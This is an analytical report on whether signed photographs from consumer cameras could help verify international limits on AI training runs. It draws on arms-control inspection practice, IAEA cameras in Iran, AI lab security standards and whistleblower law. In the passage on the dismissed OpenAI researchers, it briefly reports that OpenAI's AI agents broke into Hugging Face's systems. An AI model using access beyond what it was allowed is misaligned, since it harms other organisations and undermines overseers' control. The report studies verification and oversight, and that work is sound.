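The host has certified every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the inspectors choose. The inspectors can dismantle the copies they take home, because these have never been near anything secret.

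The protection depends on how many copies they examine. Suppose there are $n$ copies, the host has secretly altered $m$ of them, and the inspectors take $k$ home. If dismantling always reveals an alteration, the chance that they use an altered device and find only clean ones at home is

$$P = \frac{m}{n} \cdot \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n-1}{k}}$$

With ten copies and three taken home, the host's best option is to alter two, which gives it about a 13% chance of success and a 53% chance of discovery. Few governments would accept those odds if discovery meant a public accusation of cheating.

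The assumption about dismantling is the weak point. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) points out that complex components are harder to authenticate and that processors are likely to be the most complex. Designers therefore prefer simple, modular equipment with source code that inspectors can read. Modern phones have almost none of these qualities. Random selection also can't reveal a flaw in the shared design, because every copy has it.

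Inspectors can test devices for tampering as well as dismantle them. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies a method from software security in which testers feed many random or unusual inputs to two systems that should behave alike, then compare the responses. This may catch alterations that are hard to see in the hardware, but a host could program a device to misbehave only on an input that the testers were unlikely to try.

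New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, contained a milder version of these procedures. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed the host to supply the radiation detectors if both sides agreed. The host first had to give the other side one unit of each model to buy or examine. It then brought up to three sets to each point of entry, where the other side could partly disassemble them and seal their cases. Inspectors who arrived later checked the containers for tampering and chose the sets they wanted.

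The host also supplied satellite receivers for confirming the location of missile silos. Before leaving the point of entry, the inspectors could test two receivers at two places with known coordinates. The escort chose one place and an inspector chose the other. A reading passed if it was within 12 seconds of arc in latitude and longitude, which is about

$$12 \times 31\ \text{m} \approx 370\ \text{m}$$

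in latitude. The inspectors then sealed the receivers until they reached the silo. The treaty also forbade both sides to interfere deliberately with the navigation signals. This was a cheap way to make a host's location data believable, and it worked without access to the receiver's software.

### Photographs taken by the host

Inspectors who visit a site in person have much less freedom with a camera than the IAEA's permanent installations might suggest. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives them "the right to have photographs taken at their request". A representative of the inspected state or facility takes the pictures. New START had similar rules in more detail:

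| | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Must be able to produce instant prints | The host's digital camera, of a commercially available make, with at least 10 megapixels |
| View | The inspectors request the picture | Both sides agree on the view, using the viewfinder or screen |
| Who takes the picture | The host's representative | The host's escort, with the camera on a tripod |
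| Quality check | The inspectors decide whether the picture is what they requested | The inspectors confirm that the print is sharp and detailed enough |
| Record | Each side keeps a copy | Both sides sign the prints in the inspection report |

The host takes the picture to keep secrets out of the frame. The inspectors are standing in front of the object and can immediately compare it with the print, so they could catch a dishonest host who supplied a doctored camera. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they can have an unsatisfactory picture retaken. Under New START, the escort also had to place a measuring stick against the object so that the photograph recorded its size.

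Neither annex requires a cryptographic signature on these photographs. If the two copies under the Chemical Weapons Convention later differed, each side could accuse the other of altering one. New START reduced this risk by having the inspection team leader and an escort sign each print in ink. Their signatures also prove that both people had seen the object and accepted the description written on the photograph, which a camera's signature does not prove.

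Both treaties use photographs mainly to clarify doubts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the host's explanation of an object or building doesn't satisfy the inspectors, they can request a photograph and include it in their report with the unresolved question. Officials elsewhere can then use the photograph to consider the question.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its Technical Secretariat to keep inspectors' equipment in custody and protect it against unauthorised alteration. The host country may check the equipment at the point of entry and exclude anything that doesn't match the approved description. New START let the host impound equipment that could perform functions unrelated to the inspection, and prohibited inspectors from using personal electronics at the site. An ordinary phone would have fallen under both New START rules, even if it signed its pictures.

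### The disputes over cameras in Iran

All these arrangements depend on the host's continued cooperation. In February 2021 Iran began withholding recordings made by some of the IAEA's cameras. The IAEA could have used the signatures to check that nobody had altered the recordings, and the timestamps to look for missing periods, only if Iran had later handed them over.

In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj and destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras. When Iran showed inspectors the remains, the camera's storage medium was missing. A signature could not recover the pictures or show who had removed them. Iranian officials also suspected that the saboteurs had used the cameras, but the IAEA rejected this. Signed recordings would not have settled that dispute, which was about certification, because a camera can sign every picture correctly and still leak information.

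Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022. After a later deal, the IAEA confirmed that it was reinstalling cameras at several sites but did not specify how many or where, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. The new cameras could not show how many centrifuges Iran had built while nobody was recording.

The head of the IAEA (2025) told its board in September 2025 that the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites that June had led to a complete suspension of inspections. Iran and the IAEA had just agreed on how to resume them, but in November 2026 the agency still lacked access to the key sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September and no other facility. The IAEA could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of its declared material.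 Before the attacks, it had calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Old recordings with valid signatures may help confirm where some of that material once was, but not where it is now.

The missing recordings did not prove that Iran had diverted anything either. A state may disconnect a camera to hide a violation, to gain leverage in negotiations, or because it thinks an enemy is using the pictures to choose targets. Inspectors can treat a deliberate gap as a breach of the monitoring rules, because a breach is much easier to prove than what happened during the gap.

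### Control of the keys, the mounting and the view

The IAEA knows which cameras it has installed, so it can keep its own list of trusted public keys. If it suspects one camera, it can stop trusting that camera's key without affecting the others. An organisation that receives a photograph from a consumer phone depends on Apple or Google to certify the right keys and revoke the bad ones.

IAEA inspectors also see the room before they fix a camera in place. To fool the camera with a screen or print, the host would have to put the fake image in front of the lens between two pictures, match the earlier view, and stay out of sight of any other camera in the hall. By contrast, a person with a signing phone can carry it to a screen in another building and try as many times as needed.

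The fixed view allows a recording to serve as evidence that something did not happen. If the cameras cover every route by which a cask could leave a hall, and there are no long gaps between pictures, uneventful pictures are good evidence that the cask is still there. A phone's user chooses where to point it, when to start and which pictures to hand over, so similar pictures from a phone would not show what happened outside the frame or between shots.

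## Whether an insider could use a signing device inside a secured AI facility

Weapons inspectors can rely on their cameras because the host has agreed to them. An employee who wants to photograph a forbidden training run with a signing phone has no such agreement, and the company may not allow the phone into the room. In an ordinary office the employee probably has a phone, but in a data hall the operator decides whether phones are allowed. In an isolated high-security area, an employee could not use one unless the company, and perhaps its government, consented.

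### Security levels and device rules

AI developers don't publish their security levels, as the security specialist Lisa Thiergart notes in an undated talk, *Security*. The best public guide is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND. It defines five levels of protection for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and level 5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

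Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the levels to research ideas. These are harder to protect than weights because someone can pass them on in a short conversation or read them off a screen. Several of the measures would also affect a witness with a camera:

| Level | Measures that affect phones and photographs |
|---|---|
| 2 | The company manages any phone that connects to sensitive systems |
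| 3 | No personal devices for AI research, clean desks, limits on screen capture, random spot checks |
| 4 | Phones and watches stay outside secure research areas, biometric entry logs, exit screening that covers photographs |
| 5 | The physical standards of US facilities for classified intelligence, and no remote work on sensitive research |

These benchmarks come from expert judgement and aren't binding. Thiergart personally estimates that most leading developers are finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that a few may have started on level 4.

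The level 5 standards come from the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where American officials handle classified intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 705 has governed these rooms since 2010, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) accompanies it. A January 2025 memorandum requires all SCIFs in the United States to comply with the directive by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026).

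Older US rules, from 2005, graded portable devices by what they could do, regardless of who owned them. Officials could freely admit low-risk devices, such as calculators, that neither recorded nor transmitted. *Portable Electronic Device (PED) Mitigation*, a sample table for these rules, lists devices that record pictures, video or sound as a separate category. A signing phone both records and transmits, so it would have been far from low-risk.

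*ICS 705-1*, the standard that implements the directive, applies to intelligence agencies and other bodies the government designates. A private AI company would presumably have to follow it only if it handled classified intelligence, but could adopt the rules voluntarily. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that developers adopt a subset of them. In the draft, they thank security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

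### An ordinary office

At level 3 and below, the benchmarks don't require offices to keep phones out of the building. Level 3 bans employees from using their own phones or laptops for research, and the limits on screen capture apply to work computers. If Thiergart's estimate is right, an employee in most AI offices could physically take a signed photograph of a monitor.

The company may still forbid it. Employment contracts normally prohibit copying confidential information. At level 3, staff also sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, which is a set of secrets that only people on a list may see.

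Researchers often follow training runs from their desks, so an office is a likely place to find a dashboard worth photographing. But a company that knew a run was forbidden would have good reason to move the work somewhere with stricter security. A photograph from an ordinary office is therefore most likely to reveal a breach that the company didn't recognise, or that a few managers had hidden from everyone else.

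### A data hall

A data hall is the room that contains the servers. The people who work there are mostly technicians, and their employer may be a separate company that rents space to the AI developer. Such companies commonly forbid photography without permission, partly to protect their other customers. Rules on whether technicians may carry phones probably vary by operator.

At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include tamper sensors on server racks and shielding around the most sensitive systems, such as training clusters, to block radio signals. A phone inside the shielding could still sign a picture, but only offline.

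Technicians can see the hardware but usually not what it is computing, and the researchers who can see the computation may never visit the hardware. Compartments limit what each person knows, and at level 4 no single insider should be able to gather a complete set of a company's research secrets. A monitoring body might therefore need recordings from two people who have never met, and evidence that both recordings concern the same machines. According to RAND's 2024 report, some operations and legal staff have emergency access to very sensitive information, so a few people may have a wider view.

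### An isolated high-security area

Thiergart and colleagues call their isolated areas Red Zones. Any computer that can reach protected information over a network must be in a Red Zone, and the network has no outside connections. The walls block radio signals, and the draft bans wireless devices. It also prohibits windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

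An employee who used a signing phone in the facility would break its ban on wireless devices, however well the phone protects its signatures. Two people are always present, so a colleague would also probably notice someone taking photographs.

A monitoring body could not reasonably demand that phones be allowed in these areas. The members of an agreement would themselves want to stop spies from stealing powerful models, and employees could also use phones to record trade secrets. An employee could still describe from memory what they had seen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states may also learn of a violation through their intelligence services, which can work without the host's cooperation, and that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

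### What would be worth recording

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The total for a run is roughly

$$C = n \cdot p \cdot u \cdot t$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the peak speed of each chip, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and $t$ is the running time. With 20,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40% of peak speed, the run reaches the limit after

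$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^7\ \text{s} \approx 145\ \text{days}$$

Most photographs would help with only one or two of these four quantities.

A hardware label identifies the chip model, which gives $p$. It doesn't show how many chips the company has or what they are doing, so it is weak evidence that a run broke the limit. A label is more useful if the agreement also requires states to declare their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists concealed chips and undeclared data centres among the violations that whistleblowers might report. A photograph of a serial number missing from a state's declaration could be a good reason to inspect the site, although the label could be fake.

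A picture of a room helps to estimate $n$. If each rack holds 72 chips, 20,000 chips fill about 278 racks, so a photograph of 20 racks would account for only 1,440 chips. The photograph would also show only what the company could compute, and the company might be using the chips to answer customers' questions, which a limit on training wouldn't forbid.

A dashboard is the most useful thing to photograph because it may show the size and progress of the run itself. A standard approximation for large language models is

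$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model has processed in training. A dashboard showing $10^{12}$ parameters and $2 \times 10^{13}$ tokens implies $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is over the limit.

However, many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and $N$ should count only those. If the model in the photograph uses a tenth of its parameters, the total falls to $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, well within the limit. A photograph that shows the full number of parameters but not the share used for each token could therefore support either side.

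If the insider photographs the counter while it is still below the limit, the company can say that it planned to stop in time. A planned total on the same screen would make that claim harder to believe, and a later picture showing the counter above the limit would make it irrelevant.

A recording of spoken instructions can show what people knew and intended, which the other recordings rarely do. For example, a manager might tell staff to report one large run as two smaller ones. But people speak loosely at work, and "we're going over the limit" could refer to a budget. Investigators would mainly use such a recording to decide which records to request. Making the recording may also be illegal, since California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded.

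### How the company could identify the witness

Details that help investigators place a photograph also help the company find out who took it. The level 4 benchmark includes biometric logs of who entered a high-risk room and when. Suppose 200 people may enter a control room, and 12 are inside when one of them takes a picture. That leaves 12 suspects. If the witness takes pictures on three different days, and people's schedules are independent, the expected number of other employees who were present every time is only about

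$$200 \times \left(\frac{12}{200}\right)^3 \approx 0.04$$

People on the same shift have similar schedules, so the real number would be higher. Even so, a series of photographs is much more dangerous for the witness than a single one. A company can compare bounded capture times, such as those in Apple Reference Image, with its entry logs in the same way. The camera's height and angle may also show where the photographer was sitting.

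The text on the screen may also identify the witness. At level 4, copies of critical data carry markers that are unique to each user or team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend "canary traps", in which a company plants slightly different versions of a document or setting and watches for one to appear outside. Ten details with two versions each make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, enough to give each of a thousand employees a different copy.

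Canary traps can also spoil the evidence. An employee might take a genuine photograph of a genuine company document without knowing that the company had falsified the number they wanted to show. The company could then truthfully say that the number was wrong. A monitoring body should look for the same figure in another source before accusing anyone.

Other evidence may be on the employee's phone or with its maker, and a court could order the employee or the maker to produce it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, as writing that former colleagues there fear searches of their personal phones for messages to dismissed researchers and outside groups.

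OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers at the same time, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

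OpenAI did not explain the violations further, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), so outsiders can't judge which account is right. The case didn't involve secret photographs, but an employee who photographed a control room without permission could expect much less tolerance than Korbak, who says that talking to METR was his job.

### Legal protection and its limits

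An employee who takes such a photograph may be liable for breach of confidence or for misusing a trade secret. In a facility for classified information, taking the picture could also be a crime. Whistleblower laws offer some protection, but generally more for reporting than for gathering evidence.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act doesn't include international monitoring bodies among these recipients, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material.

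The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further by protecting people from liability for acquiring the information they report, unless the acquisition was itself a crime, such as trespassing or hacking. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it does not change the rules on classified information. An employee who reported a breach of an international agreement might have no protection until the EU wrote the agreement's limits into its own law.

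An agreement could include its own protections for whistleblowers. The draft treaty on superintelligence would protect "Covered Whistleblowers" who provide credible information in good faith, including information about prohibited training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that such a programme would take less than a year to set up. That estimate may be realistic for the channels, but asylum only helps someone who can leave the country. The agreement should also specify whether it protects an employee who broke company rules to take a photograph, because if it protected only the report, the employer could still take action over the photograph.

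### Recording with the host's consent

An agreement could avoid many of these risks by authorising someone to record. Each scheme would need consent from different parties:

| Scheme | Who would have to consent | What the host would fear |
|---|---|---|
| A device issued by the monitoring body | The host state, the developer and whoever approves equipment for the secure area | A hidden transmitter, or pictures of unrelated secrets |
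| A sealed camera on site | The same parties, plus the building's owner and any other tenants | Constant observation, and data leaving an isolated network |
| A recording room | The host state, the developer and the employee who speaks | Employees revealing more than the investigation needs |
| Embedded outside evaluators | At present, mainly the developer | Evaluators taking secrets to rivals or publishing them |

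#### An issued device

A signing device for a Red Zone could not contain a radio, which excludes every ordinary phone. The monitoring body could instead issue a simple camera with a wired connection and certify its signing key. Both sides could examine copies of the camera beforehand, using the procedures arms inspectors have developed for shared equipment.

The camera would suit a visiting inspector better than a secret witness, because the employer would know who had it. Under the draft treaty, credible information can lead to a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, so an employee's photograph might only need to be good enough to justify a visit, during which inspectors could make their own recordings. The treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so a country with a seat on the council might be able to block it. After approval, the inspected country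 would have to grant access within 24 hours, and both it and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors.

While the inspectors waited, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The company could still stop a training run and delete its logs, but it would struggle to remove 278 racks unnoticed. A camera issued for such an inspection would therefore be more useful for recording the hardware than the dashboards.

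#### A sealed camera

A fixed camera could show whether anyone added or removed racks, although not what the chips were computing. The host's main concern would be what else left the building with the pictures. If the camera takes a 4 MB picture every ten minutes, it produces 576 MB a day. Someone who secretly used this connection to steal one terabyte of model weights would need

$$\frac{10^{12}}{5.76 \times 10^8} \approx 1{,}736\ \text{days}$$

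or almost five years. A research idea, however, could leave in a single picture of a whiteboard. The camera should therefore face the racks and doors, away from screens and desks.

The pictures could also stay inside the building, with only their hashes sent out. With SHA-256, 144 pictures a day produce 4,608 bytes of hashes. Inspectors could later view the pictures on site and use the hashes to check that nobody had altered them. The host could recompute each hash before releasing it, to confirm that the camera wasn't sending anything else. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes one-way data links for level 5 facilities that run trained models. A similar link could let the hashes out without letting anyone send commands in.

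Companies may resist even this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters, which would at least give fewer companies a reason to object.

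#### A recording room

The monitoring body would control a signing camera kept in a recording room. An employee could make a statement there, or the company could display records on a screen while both sides watched. The camera would never enter the research area, so the company could check each document before anyone recorded it. The company could also alter a document at that stage, so the monitoring body would need to compare it with other records.

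An employee who volunteered to visit the room would reveal themselves to the company. Routine visits would solve part of this problem, because the company couldn't tell which employee had reported something. Suppose the body interviews a random 5% of staff every three months, and five people know about a violation. The chance of interviewing at least one of them in a given round is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

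and over two years, or eight rounds, it rises to about 87%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions regular in-person contact as a way to encourage whistleblowers, and warns that it would be harder to arrange without a formal, cooperative programme.

The room should preferably be away from the company's premises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends interviewing AI personnel in neutral places with guarantees of safety. An employee is likely to speak more freely where the company's managers can't see who comes and goes. The host would have less control over what the employee revealed, so it would probably insist on limits to the questions.

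#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that METR staff and a contractor had already worked in OpenAI's offices for six days during the Hugging Face investigation.

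The companies fear that evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes discussions about having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. If employees watched the evaluators constantly, a signing camera would be hard to misuse, but other staff might be afraid to talk to the evaluators.

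On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they give much less access than OpenAI promised. The evaluators can't use the company's internal chat system, for instance, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The projects study how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors and tests them, and none aims to verify a limit on the size of training runs.

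The terms would also restrict what an evaluator could do with a recording. Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A signed audio recording would show that a conversation took place, but probably wouldn't count as independent evidence that what the employee said was true. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

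If an agreement gave evaluators access to complete training logs, they would rarely need to photograph a dashboard. They could calculate the size of a training run from the logs and compare the result with power use or chip inventories. A signing camera would be more useful for things the logs don't record, such as the labels on the chips or the number of racks in a room. The evaluators would also need the right to pass those records to the monitoring body without the developer's approval, which the November agreements were not designed to give them.

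## What a valid signature proves about a leaked recording, and what it does not

Suppose an employee does get a photograph out of the company, despite the device rules. It shows a dashboard on which a training run has reached $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and the agreement's limit is $10^{26}$. The signature is valid. The monitoring body now has to consider a ladder of claims, most of which are harder to support than the one before:

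1. Nobody has changed the signed bytes.
2. A key belonging to this type of device signed them.
3. An image sensor received this light.
4. It did so within a certain time window.
5. The device was in the company's building.
6. The monitor showed real data.
7. The run broke the agreement.
8. The employee is acting in good faith.

A valid signature supports the first two claims on any of these devices and the next two on some of them. It provides almost no support for the remaining claims.

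### Claims that the signature supports

A valid signature is close to conclusive evidence that nobody has changed the signed bytes since signing. To make another picture match the signature, a forger would need a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, which would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. At $10^{18}$ attempts per second, that is more than $10^{51}$ years. But the signature doesn't rule out changes made before signing, or changes to bytes that the hash leaves out, such as the GPS position in a Pixel photograph.

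The certificate is good evidence of the device type if the maker has kept its keys safe and the examiner has checked for revocation. C2PA lets a device fetch its certificate's revocation status when it signs. This may save the examiner from making a revealing online query, but it can't show whether the certificate was revoked later. The examiner should also read the certificate itself, because an attacker can use look-alike letters in a manifest to make an unknown name resemble a trusted one.

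A valid signature does not necessarily prove that an image sensor captured the recording. *Media Integrity and Authentication* points out that even when an offline device's manifest validates, its statements may be inaccurate, including the statement that a camera captured the recording. On a Pixel 10, that statement depends on Android, which Buchanan's attack bypassed. On an iPhone 18 Pro, the sensor's own signature supports it directly, but neither phone's signature shows what the light reaching the sensor came from.

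A Pixel's secure clock, or the two server times in an Apple reference image, can show that the sensor captured the picture after the agreement took effect. But the signature doesn't show when the training run took place. The employee may have opened the record of a run that finished in April, before the agreement, and photographed it in June.

### Claims that need other evidence

A signed GPS position would be weak evidence of which building a photograph was taken in. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, notes that someone could trick a camera's sensors by spoofing GPS signals. An untampered camera would then sign a false position. The contents of the photograph are probably better evidence. Inspectors who later visited the room could compare its ceiling, cable routes and furniture with the photograph, unless the company had refitted the room.

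The claim that the monitor showed real data is the hardest to establish from the photograph. The employee could have photographed a fake control panel, a number planted to catch leakers, dummy data in a software test, or a forecast for a planned run. Investigators would need evidence from the company's computers, such as training logs, to rule these out.

Real data may not show a breach either. If the dashboard's estimate was 15% too high (an invented figure), the true total was

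$$\frac{1.1 \times 10^{26}}{1.15} \approx 9.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, which is within the limit. The agreement's counting rules also matter. They might leave out work that the company repeated after a crash, or they might add later training of the same model to the original run. The body would have to settle such points from the text of the agreement.

The employee's motive doesn't settle whether the breach was real, since a malicious employee can photograph a real breach and even an honest one can be deceived by a planted number. Motive matters mainly because the employee may have left something out, such as a second screen showing that the authorities had approved the run. It may also affect the employee's legal protection.

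### How the devices compare

The devices differ in how well they support the first four claims and in what they reveal about the photographer. The table includes the IAEA's surveillance camera only for comparison, because an employee could not smuggle one in.

| | Sony Alpha | Canon EOS R1 | Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro | IAEA camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of signing | Camera's chipset | Inside the camera | Security chip, after Android has handled the picture | Image sensor, then Apple's servers | Near the sensor, in a sealed housing |
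| Time proof | Time from Sony's server, if connected | Trusted timestamp through Canon's paid service | Secure clock, even offline | Earliest and latest times from Apple's servers | Continuous series, sent live or stored |
| Defence against recapture | Depth check | None announced | None announced | Not specified | Inspectors choose the position and view |
| Linkability | Probably linkable if one certificate signs many pictures | Probably the same | Not by outsiders; by Google if it kept logs | Not by outsiders, once developed; by Apple | Linkable by design |
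| Revocation | By certificate | By certificate | By certificate, so one picture at a time | By picture or by sensor | The IAEA stops trusting the camera's key |
| Whom the checker must trust | Sony and the certificate authority | Canon and the certificate authority | Google, including Android | Apple, including its servers | The IAEA and the equipment's designers |

None of the consumer devices has a dependable defence against recapture when the photograph is of a monitor. The iPhone gives the best evidence that nobody replaced the picture between the sensor and the file. The Pixel gives the most exact time in a building without a signal. Which phone is better depends on what the company is likely to dispute, though an employee will usually have only one.

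### How far a signature changes the odds

The body can estimate how much a signature should change its opinion of a leak. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a leak is "genuine" if the monitor really showed the company's data on a forbidden run, and "fabricated" if somebody staged or generated the picture. Before checking for a signature, the body thinks one in five such leaks is genuine, so the odds are 1 to 4.

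Suppose that 5% of genuine leaks carry a valid signature. The rate is low because few employees have a signing device with them, and many files lose their manifests on the way. Suppose that 1% of fabricated leaks carry one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.05}{0.01} = \frac{5}{4}$$

Odds of 5 to 4 mean a probability of 5/9, or about 56%. The signature nearly triples the probability, but a body that accused companies at that probability would be wrong almost half the time.

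If the photograph has no signature, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.24$$

which is a probability of about 19%. It hardly falls because nearly all leaks lack a signature, whether they are genuine or not.

The result depends on the ratio between the rates at which genuine and fabricated leaks carry a valid signature, and cryptography has limited influence on that ratio. If a well-resourced forger can stage signed pictures as often as honest insiders produce them, both rates are 5%, and a valid signature leaves the probability that a leak is genuine at 20%. If such forgers produce a quarter of the fabricated leaks and ordinary forgers the rest, 2% of all fabrications carry a signature, and a valid one raises the probability to about 38%.

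A valid signature could even count against a photograph. If forgers signed half their fakes, while only 5% of genuine leaks carried a signature, a valid signature would lower the probability that the photograph is genuine to about 2%. This is plausible because a forger who has planned an operation for months will bring a signing phone, while a frightened employee uses whatever device is at hand.

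### When a state forges the picture or controls the signing

A government is the most obvious well-resourced forger. It could rent a room, install racks and a monitor, and photograph the staged scene with a phone bought from a shop. This would probably cost less than breaking into the phone and would leave no cryptographic flaw for anyone to discover later.

A government might also control part of the signing chain. C2PA's threat model assumes that attackers do not have the private keys, though they may try to get them. This is reasonable for criminals, but not for a government that can order a company to sign with the company's own keys.

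Besides making a manufacturer certify a false key, the government could make a certificate authority issue a certificate that described a forger's computer as a phone. Unless the validator accepts only the expected authority for each type of device, one compromised authority may be enough. If a trust list contained 12 authorities, and each had an independent 2% chance of being under a hostile government's control (again invented numbers), the chance that at least one was would be

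$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 22\%$$

A monitoring body could reduce this risk by removing authorities it didn't need from its own validator.

In Apple's system, viewers check the cloud service's signature, so anyone who could make that service accept a false picture would not need a sensor key. The public log of server software makes it riskier to change that software secretly. According to InfoQ, developers objected that the photographer's anonymity also depends on Apple's cloud.

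Whoever controls the chain could also discredit a genuine photograph. Apple can revoke a single picture, so a government that wanted to protect an AI company could order Apple to revoke the employee's picture. The body should save proof that the picture passed every check on arrival, and investigate any later revocation. Under the C2PA standard, an authority can limit a revocation to signatures from a certain period. If a key leaked in August, a picture with an outside timestamp from January could remain valid. A maker that revoked every signature regardless of date would need to explain why.

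The persuasiveness of the signature therefore depends partly on which country controls the chain. The US government has the most power over Apple, and it has little reason to forge an iPhone photograph that incriminates an American AI company. But if such a photograph incriminates a Chinese company, the Chinese government can say that the US might have pressured Apple, and the signature can't be used to rule this out. A second photograph from a Japanese camera would then help more than one from a Pixel, since Google is American too.

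### The optimists and the sceptics

Apple (2026) announced that iPhone users "can now prove the authenticity of a photo". In its security paper, Apple is a little more exact and guarantees a real photograph taken by a real iPhone sensor at a specific time. Gregory, of WITNESS, values the certainty of the main check, because a signature either verifies or doesn't, while a fraud detector gives only a probability.

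Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses, including journalism and legal evidence. The ACLU doubts that even a completely locked-down chain of hardware and software would stop a dedicated adversary.

Several criticisms of C2PA do not apply to Apple's system. For example, Apple signs both of its time limits with the sensor data, so nobody can swap them the way they can swap a C2PA timestamp. C2PA validators from different makers can disagree about the same file. Apple avoids this by relying on its own software for the check, but that means nobody can verify the result fully independently.

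The Arizona election file stopped validating within about a year, although C2PA's *Security Considerations* claims that people can validate manifests indefinitely, even after the signing credentials expire. That claim presumably assumes a trusted timestamp.

The sceptics' advice makes sense for a newspaper reader with a free checking tool. It is too strict for a monitoring body that runs its own validator, checks for revocation and only has to decide whether to open an investigation. Such a body will also consider unsigned photographs, which are easier to fake, so it would be odd to give a signed one no extra weight.

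However, the sceptics are right that a valid signature is not enough for a finding against the company, and not only because of the flaws they found in C2PA. Even if Apple's system did everything its paper promises, the company could still answer that a real sensor had photographed a fake dashboard, and better engineering in the phone cannot remove that defence.

### What a missing signature means

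In TV Technology, Bruce MacCormack, who chairs the IPTC's committee on media provenance, describes C2PA as an "express lane" for media from trusted signers. Unsigned footage may need more manual checks, but the lack of a signature doesn't make it suspicious. This is a good rule for a monitoring body, and it is consistent with the small drop from 20% to 19% in the example.

The rule may become harder to follow as signing spreads. Lynch and Hanna, of Google, want to divide media into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without. That division is accurate, but many people will probably take it to mean real and fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* says that people may grow more sceptical of media without provenance, and that such media, for example citizens' recordings of human-rights abuses, may need other evidence. The ACLU worries that viewers will dismiss a video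 of abuses by the authorities because the person filming couldn't afford the right device.

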